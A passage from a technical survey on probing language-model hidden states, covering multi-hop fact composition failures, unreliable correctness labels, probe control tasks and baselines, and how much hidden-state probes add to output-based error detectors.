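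On four-fact questions, Llama 3 8B's final answer appeared at layer 4.24 on average, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.61. The researchers call this layer-order inversion. A hidden state can depend only on lower layers, so an answer at layer 4 can't have come from a bridge entity that formed at layer 5 or 6.

On average, two-fact questions show no inversion, which agrees with *Hopping Too Late*. But the final answer came first in 37.2% of the two-fact questions where both entities appeared, compared with 69.8% for four facts. So it isn't unusual for a question to depart from the expected order, even when the model answers it correctly.

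The evidence for inversion is mixed. Selecting the descriptions that were best overall reduced the gap on four-fact questions to 0.17 layers, and in GPT-J the bridge entity appears first on average. Long chains may also end more often in common answers, such as countries, which can appear in a description by chance. The researchers looked for entities only at the subject and the last token, so a bridge entity might have formed earlier at one of the words between them.

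Liu and colleagues propose that the lower layers recall many related entities at once, including some from later in the chain, and that attention in the upper layers extracts the answer from them. To test whether the early appearance of an answer matters, they replaced hidden states in a normal run with states from a run with noise added to the subject. In GPT-J, damaging early states at the last few tokens lowered the probability of the right answer more than damaging the subject did. In Llama 3 8B, which has the clearest inversion, it had a much smaller effect than damaging the subject, so this model seems to depend less on those early states.

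The researchers identify two failures in the incorrect group. In failed recall, the entities from later in the chain appear less often in the early layers, even though the model can state each fact when asked separately. In failed extraction, the final answer appears but doesn't become dominant in the upper layers, where it may be no more common than the bridge entities. In the missing group, even the first bridge entity appears less often at the subject.

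These are differences between groups of questions, and Liu and colleagues don't assign individual errors to one failure or repair them. Failed extraction is close to a restatement of the error, since a model that gives a wrong answer has usually failed to make the right one dominant. Failed recall is more informative because it concerns earlier layers.

### Facts that the upper layers can't look up

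Nobody knows exactly which facts and combinations a pretrained model's training data contained. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, avoided this problem by training an 8-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts. For 95% of the facts, training also included questions that combined them in pairs. The remaining 5% appeared only as single facts. The table shows how the model did on new combinations.

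| First fact seen in combinations | Second fact seen in combinations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect accuracy |
| No | Yes | Over 80% |
| Yes | No | Almost always wrong |
| No | No | Almost always wrong |

The model had learned nearly all the single facts, so it didn't fail for lack of knowledge. It also formed the bridge entity, which was clearly present under the logit lens by layer 5 of 8. When the entity's hidden state at that layer was replaced with a state for the same entity from a different fact, the trained model usually still gave the right answer. So its representation of an entity had become largely independent of the fact that led to it.

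Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to what the upper layers learned. When the model answers a single-fact question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output. In these cases, a linear formula could predict the final state from the layer 5 state almost perfectly. In a two-hop question, the upper layers have to look up the second fact, which they had learned to do only for facts that occurred as the second step of a training question. Blocking attention to the bridge entity in layers 6 to 8 reduced two-hop accuracy to nearly zero, while a similar block hardly affected single-fact questions.

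The researchers tested this explanation by training only the upper layers on the missing facts, presented as hidden states instead of words. Accuracy improved substantially on both kinds of question that the model had failed. They also trained a model whose upper four layers share their parameters with the lower four, so that anything the lower layers learn is available for the second step. Its accuracy was 97% when only the second fact had not been combined with others in training. When neither fact had been, its accuracy was 84%, although an appendix gives about 60%.

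This supports the idea behind back-patching that the upper layers may be unable to look up a fact stored in the lower layers. But here the bridge entity formed at the usual layer and the second step still failed, so the failure doesn't require a late bridge entity. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports a similar failure with facts about 100,000 individuals. A model could give a person's friend and that friend's birthday when asked separately, but it almost always failed when one question combined the two steps, if the individuals were absent from such combined questions in training. Large pretrained models are trained on many facts in many contexts, so we can't assume that their errors have the same cause.

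### Diagnosing one wrong answer

Suppose a model has to complete "The capital of the country of which Aníbal Ponce was a citizen is". Ponce was Argentine, so the answer is Buenos Aires. If the model gets this wrong, its answer gives a first clue to the source of the error.

| Answer | Likely failure | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | The bridge entity outranked the final answer | Whether "Buenos Aires" has the next highest score |
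| Santiago | The model used the wrong bridge entity, Chile | Ask for Ponce's citizenship |
| Rosario | The model found Argentina but not its capital | Ask for the capital of Argentina |

If the model answers both single-fact questions correctly, it probably knows the facts and failed to combine them. The hidden states could help explain such a failure, but most of the methods above can't establish the cause of an individual error.

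If Patchscopes finds Argentina at Ponce's name, the model probably formed the bridge entity. If it doesn't, we learn little, because in Biran and colleagues' experiments Patchscopes also missed the bridge entity in 25% to 54% of correct answers. We also can't tell from the layer at which Argentina appears whether it appeared late. The bridge entity appeared at most three layers later on average in wrong answers than in correct ones, and we don't know how much the layer varies between questions.

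A successful back-patch shows that the model can reach the answer when some of its layers reprocess its own state from a later layer. If the researcher tried every pair of layers, the success may be luck. The repair would be convincing if the researcher had chosen the pair in advance on other questions and used a state from another prompt as a control, but it would still need explaining. Biran and colleagues attribute such repairs to a bridge entity that formed too late, whereas Liu and colleagues argue that back-patching strengthens a weak recall of the final answer.

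Replacing only the bridge entity, as Zhang and colleagues did in their small model, would be more informative. A researcher could take a hidden state that represents Argentina from another question and insert it at Ponce's name, at the layer where bridge entities normally form. If the model then answered "Buenos Aires", the original bridge entity was probably missing, wrong or late. If it still answered "Rosario", the second step more likely failed. Inserting a state for Chile should produce "Santiago", which would confirm that the model uses the inserted country to look up a capital.

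## Checking probes against ground truth and against the output

Using a probe on hidden states to diagnose a wrong answer is worthwhile only if the probe is accurate and provides information that the model's output doesn't. Researchers check accuracy by comparing the probe's predictions with ground truth, but some of the labels they use as ground truth are unreliable. In recent comparisons, adding hidden states often improved an error detector only slightly when it already made good use of the model's text and probabilities.

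### What the labels can get wrong

| Label | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated evidence | The supporting facts in HotpotQA | It marks what a person needs, but the model may rely on another sentence or on memory |
| Facts resampled for each prompt | Which person has which task | The label is exact, but the task is artificial |
| Human results | The share of contestants who solve a problem | It depends on who took part and measures difficulty for people |
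| Repeated model answers | 7 of 10 sampled answers are correct | Few samples make it noisy, and it inherits any errors in scoring the answers |
| Answer matching | Word overlap with a reference answer | Correct answers in other words, or with extra detail, may count as errors |

Labels are cleanest when the facts are resampled for each prompt. In the binding experiments by Ravulapalli and colleagues, every prompt pairs people and tasks afresh, so a probe can't succeed by learning which task usually goes with "clerk". But a probe may still predict an exact label without using the intended information. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* asked Qwen3-0.6B whether a conclusion follows from premises, and created the wrong conclusions by changing one detail of a correct one. A probe distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.962. Without the premises it still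 reached 0.817, partly because a negated conclusion often sounds implausible by itself. When the change only swapped the roles of two things, removing the premises lowered the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.592, so in those cases the probe did depend on the premises.

Labels from repeated answers can depend on how the experimenter ran the model. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) found that 60.6% of answers to school mathematics problems counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens. When the limit was 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers from which a program could extract a result were correct. A probe trained on the labels from the 224-token runs would partly learn to predict which answers run long.

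Answer matching is the most common source of labels for factual questions. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, tested it on 900 answers from three open models, each checked by a person. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

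Two people labelled the same 300 answers and agreed with a kappa of 0.808. Automatic labels agreed less with the human ones and tended to err in one direction. Suppose the reference answer to a question about the host city of the 1900 Olympics is "Paris", and a model replies "Paris, during the World's Fair". The addition is true but isn't in the reference. A judge that looks for unsupported statements will mark the reply as an error, while a judge that looks for false statements will not.

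This difference in instructions greatly changed how GPT-5.4 judged Mistral 7B's 300 answers. When prompted to check for support, it marked 144 correct answers as errors and missed no errors, for a kappa of 0.021. When prompted to check factual correctness, it marked 40 correct answers as errors and missed 17 errors, and kappa rose to 0.619. ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, was too lenient. Even with the threshold that best fitted these answers, it accepted 83 wrong answers and rejected 6 correct ones.

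Poor labels can make a detector look better than it is. Labels based on word overlap depend on an answer's length and format, so any detector that picks up length will predict part of the label. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that detection scores based on word overlap fell steeply when a language model validated against human judgements labelled the answers instead. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* found a similar problem when models had to write a conclusion themselves. With labels based on keywords, probes predicted correctness on new material with an AUROC of 0.856, but ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and completeness, reached 0.870. With labels from two stronger models, the share of answers labelled correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was then 0.947 using the visible features and 0.818 using the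 hidden states.

### Separate data for training and choosing the layer

Reporting the best of many layers on the test data overstates the result, by an amount that varies. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* chose the layer using only the training data in each of 30 rounds of testing. It picked layer 18 every time, and the score differed by at most 0.001 from the score without this precaution. This matters more when the claimed advantage is small. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared the best of 29 layers with the best of four baselines, and a test with shuffled labels suggested that advantages of around one percentage point shouldn't count as evidence.

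Related examples also have to stay on the same side of the split between training and test data. In an earlier paper, Kirin built several rows from each source item and divided the rows at random, so the training set included rows from the same items as test rows, which inflated the results. Splitting by question prevents this. For bindings or recalled facts, the training and test sets may also need different entities and sentence templates.

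### Control tasks

A probe can also score well by memorising labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure this. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an older language model, for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same in every sentence, so "run" might always be labelled a preposition. Grammatical knowledge doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label.

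They define selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task. But the neural network learns arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence that the hidden states represent grammar. The linear probe learns arbitrary labels less well, although 71.2% accuracy on them still requires a lot of memorisation.

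Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). A claim that information "appears" at the layer where a probe peaks can therefore depend on which measure is used.

Low selectivity means we can't tell whether the probe used the relevant structure or something spurious, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. It doesn't show that the property is missing. The control task can also be unreliable. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its probe reached 74.48% on a control task even though other tests suggested that the probe learned little by itself, and it questions the assumption that random labels can't be learned from the representation. A hidden state usually identifies the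 current word, which is all the control task requires. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states, so that hard-to-learn labels require more bits even if the final accuracy is high.

Control tasks are informative only when something recurs between the training and test data. If every test question is new and has its own random label, there is nothing useful to memorise, and any probe will score at chance on the control task. Researchers testing probes that predict errors therefore have to consider what might recur. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* inserts states from written reasoning into runs that answer directly, and in this setup the position in the reasoning recurs. States from earlier positions recover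 the answer more often, so a probe could score well by recognising the position alone.

One of the paper's two controls gives all states at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves the success rate there but breaks the link between labels and individual states. All 50 probes trained on the real labels had a higher AUROC than the shuffled-label control, by an average of 0.28 in the Llama model and 0.26 in the Qwen model, so the probes distinguish successful from failed states at the same position.

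A control task doesn't protect against every shortcut. Random labels have no relation to prompt length, so a probe that predicts failure from length alone would do badly on the control task and look highly selective.

### Baselines that see only the prompt

To rule out such shortcuts, a researcher can train a second predictor on the prompt alone. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* does this for length in two ways. It trains one predictor on nothing but the number of prompt tokens. It also fits each of the hidden state's 2,560 dimensions as a linear function of length, subtracts the fitted value, and trains a probe on the remainder:

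remainder(j) = h(j) − (a(j) + b(j) · length)

The subtraction removes only linear effects. If a dimension rises with length and then levels off, some information about length will remain, so the length-only predictor is still necessary.

Kazei applied a broader set of baselines to small models that either refuse or make something up when they can't answer a question. The benchmark has 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after the models' training. The baselines used the question's words, numerical features such as its length and the year it mentions, its subject area, and its expected difficulty category. Kazei compared the strongest baseline with a linear probe on the last prompt token.

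For Qwen3-1.7B, the hidden state added 2.4 percentage points of accuracy in predicting whether the answer would be correct. It added 3.0 points on questions about events before the training cutoff but was 2.5 points worse on the obscure questions alone. Most of these differences are within the 3.1 to 6.3 point variation between test groups, although repeated subsampling suggests that the small overall gain is real. The expected difficulty category is a demanding baseline because it already separates easy questions from hard ones.

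Predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer worked better. The probe beat the strongest baseline by 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B, but by only 2.2 points for Llama 3.2 3B, and that last gain is uncertain. This makes sense because the last hidden state leads directly to the first word of a refusal, while whether an answer is correct also depends on facts outside the model.

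### New datasets

A probe may pass these checks and still depend on peculiarities of one dataset. On two sets of trivia questions, Kazei's probe for Llama 3.2 3B predicted correctness 21 to 25 percentage points better than the prompt baselines, far more than for Qwen3-1.7B. When Kazei moved the Llama probe between the datasets without retraining it, it kept about 81% of its margin over always guessing the more common outcome, while the Qwen and Gemma probes lost most of theirs. Model size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen3-4B had a margin of only about 6 points on one of these sets. Kazei suggests that the difference comes from Llama's later training, which included a stage that taught the model to refuse questions it tends to answer confidently and wrongly. So how much hidden states add can depend on the model, and the probes of Orgad and colleagues, which transferred poorly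 between tasks, may not be typical.

The datasets themselves can have flaws. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six datasets and found that four of the datasets put both a correct and a false answer into the prompt. On HaluEval, one of the four, a baseline that only compares the wording of the answers reached an AUROC of 0.98. This baseline uses the reference answer, so it isn't a practical detector, but it shows that the text alone can be enough for a high score on this dataset.

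The other two datasets contain answers that models wrote freely. On HaluBench, two supervised probes on upper-layer states still worked, with AUROCs of up to 0.91, while every method that needs no labels was near chance. On RAGTruth, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57, well below the 0.73 to 0.86 that other teams report for ReDeEP and LUMINA on the same dataset. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested on about 100 RAGTruth answers, a fifth of the 500 they used, so chance alone could move an AUROC by roughly 0.12 in either direction. A test of that size could miss a weak signal but should detect one as strong as 0.8, so the disagreement probably comes from the models or how each team prepared the data.

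Success on new data isn't conclusive either, because a probe that has learned to predict the matching rule's mistakes will transfer well if the same rule labels both datasets. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* reports this for its keyword labels.

### Removing the decoded information

The checks so far concern what a probe can decode. To find out whether the model uses the information, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed it from BERT's hidden states and measured how well BERT could still predict words. One projection isn't enough, because a property usually occupies several directions. They therefore trained a linear probe, removed the directions it used, trained a new probe on what remained, and continued until no probe did better than guessing the most common label. For a single direction w of length 1, the removal step is

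h′ = h − (h·w) w

Removing directions can do damage whatever they encode, so the researchers also removed an equal number of random ones.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
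| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

A probe could identify where phrases start with 85.1% accuracy (guessing would give 59.3%), but removing this information did no harm. Removing part-of-speech information did a lot of harm, much more than removing random directions. Removing grammatical relations did the most harm, but this result is the least informative because it took out 738 of the state's 768 dimensions, and removing that many random directions was almost as destructive.

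In these runs, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers masked the word, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. Whether a model uses a property can therefore depend on the task.

Many later experiments remove only the direction their probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this isn't a valid test. Suppose a hidden state stores the same value twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new one can read y from the second copy. If the model uses the first copy, its accuracy falls even though the hidden state still contains y. If it uses the second, its accuracy doesn't change, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model doesn't need y.

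Jiang found this pattern in small models trained on artificial tasks. In a transformer that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, deleting the probe's direction reduced the model's accuracy by nearly a third, yet a newly trained probe was as accurate as before. In two small pretrained models, removing all the linearly decodable information reduced relative accuracy by 71% and 89%, compared with less than 3% for random directions. Deletion did the most damage several blocks before the layers where the probe did best, so a probe's best layer is a poor guide to where the model depends on the information.

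Even full removal erases only information that a linear probe can find. It tests whether the model depends on that information in general, so explaining a particular wrong answer still requires intervening on the failed run.

### What hidden states add to the output

Suppose a probe passes all these checks and predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.90. If the model's output probabilities also give 0.90, the hidden states may add nothing. The relevant figure is the improvement over the best predictor that doesn't use them:

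gain = AUROC(output information + hidden states) − AUROC(output information)

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured this gain with an unusually thorough baseline. It combines five blocks of information:

- the answer itself, such as the chosen letter
- surface features such as length and format
- the text of the answer
- token probabilities and agreement among repeated samples
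- the prompt

They trained a separate predictor on each of the five blocks and another model to combine the five predictions. They then added a sixth prediction from the hidden states of a layer fixed in advance, at about 70% of the network's depth.

Both tasks concern cybersecurity. In the open task, the model names the identifier of an attack technique or software weakness from its description, and the answer counts as wrong if it contains an identifier that doesn't exist. The other task is multiple choice. The table shows the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

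| Model and task | Output information | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, open | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Llama, open | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |
| Llama, multiple choice, with its full reply in the baseline | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 |

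The paper's summary reports gains of about 0.004 and 0.039. The first matches Llama's gain on the open task, although Qwen also reached 0.0043 there when the researchers turned each identifier into a separate statement and probed that statement. The second is Llama's gain on multiple choice when the baseline includes its full reply. Llama tends to explain its choice, and including the explanation in the baseline reduced the gain by about a third. For Qwen, which usually replies with just a letter, the gain hardly changed (0.0277).

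The open task leaves little room for improvement. An answer is wrong if its identifier doesn't exist, and the same identifiers can occur in the training and test data, so a predictor can learn which ones are fake. For Qwen, the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.9826. Hidden states closed about 14% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score on the open task in both models, 16% for Qwen on multiple choice, and 17% for Llama with its full reply in the baseline. The gains of 0.004 and 0.039 therefore differ mostly because the baselines left different amounts of room for improvement.

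A weaker baseline can increase the gain from hidden states even if the hidden states are no more informative. When Li and colleagues left out the token probabilities and the agreement among samples, the gain rose in both models, but the combined detector did worse overall.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* shows how a model can lose a good answer at the last step. Qwen3-0.6B said "yes" to all 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion follows, although the correct answer to half of them was "no". But its "yes" logit minus its "no" logit was usually larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUROC of 0.887. Moving the threshold for "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without using hidden states. This is a real case like the earlier counterexample about binding, where the output scores still contained the right answer.

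On the same questions, a probe of the 0.6-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.964, which was 0.076 higher than the logits' score, so it did find information that the logits did not provide. The probe's advantage fell to 0.010 at 4 billion parameters and 0.008 at 8 billion, partly because the logits of those two models already scored about 0.98, which left little room for improvement.

*Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that a linear model trained on hidden states with a few dozen known values often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's text output did, especially less common statistics. This held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. But a written number reflects only part of the information in the output probabilities, and the linear model had labelled examples to learn from. The result is therefore good evidence that hidden states are useful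 for estimating statistics, but weaker evidence that the output probabilities lacked the information.

### A text classifier that matches the probe

Kirin tested whether hidden states early in an answer can predict its success, using artificial logic puzzles and a version of Ouro, the looped model from the two-hop experiments. A probe on the hidden states of the first 48 generated tokens predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the same tokens. Kirin excluded answers that had already stated a conclusion within those tokens.

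But DeBERTa, a text classifier related to BERT, did equally well, reaching 0.770 after training on the same 48 tokens as plain text. This result depended on the labels and the choice of classifier. DeBERTa fell to 0.523 when Kirin counted the first conclusion in each answer instead of the last, and another language model trained for the same purpose reached only 0.552 on the original labels. On a second set of 1,164 questions, simple facts about the question combined with token probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.681, and the hidden states gave 0.683. Combining all of these gave 0.734, although the 95% interval for the improvement included zero (−0.006 to 0.109).

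The probe detected more than the difficulty of questions. When Kirin compared a correct and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the correct one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. A simple classifier based on word frequencies did so in 75%. On school mathematics problems, the probe scored the correct answer higher in 53% of such pairs, which is close to chance. This agrees with the earlier result that a probe on the first tokens couldn't predict which attempts at a mathematics problem would fail.

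Once the model had finished four answers to a question, adding the early probe to a baseline that used the answers' length, probabilities and agreement did not measurably improve decisions about which answers to accept.

### When a probe can still help

A probe that provides no unique information can still be useful if it takes less computation than the alternative. Repeated sampling requires the model to write several more answers, while a probe uses states the model has already computed. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's measurements, extracting the states took about 10 milliseconds per prompt and one of the two successful probes took another 111 milliseconds, while a method that compares repeated answers needed ten additional runs. But a classifier that used only token probabilities took 2 milliseconds, so a probe also has to outperform that classifier to justify the extra time.

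A probe may also provide an estimate sooner than agreement among samples, which can be measured only after the model has written them. A probe can flag a question before the first token, or an answer after a few dozen. Kirin tried to use this by starting six answers, keeping the two that the probe rated highest after 80 tokens, and then choosing between them. This solved 45.6% of the questions, compared with 40.6% for finishing three answers and choosing among those. The difference was too uncertain to count as an improvement, and the early selection used slightly more tokens.

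For diagnosing errors, the more important advantage of a probe is that it can target a particular step. The AUROC gains above measure how well wrong answers are detected, not whether hidden states help identify a missed passage, a mistaken referent or a missing bridge entity. A low token probability could accompany any of these failures, while a probe for the passage's position or the queried binding tests for one of them. A fair baseline for this purpose would also test individual steps, for example by asking the model about each fact separately or by swapping two passages and looking at the new answer.

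Comparing a probe with the output scores can also show which repair is likely to work. If the scores rank the answers well but the model always answers "yes", the threshold is the problem. If a probe finds the right answer and the scores don't, a repair would have to change or read the hidden states. If neither finds it, the model may never have computed it. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* reports an example of this last case, in which Qwen3-0.6B had to judge where an ant would end up after four to six moves. The model again answered "yes" every time, but here the logits had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so a new threshold would have made little difference.
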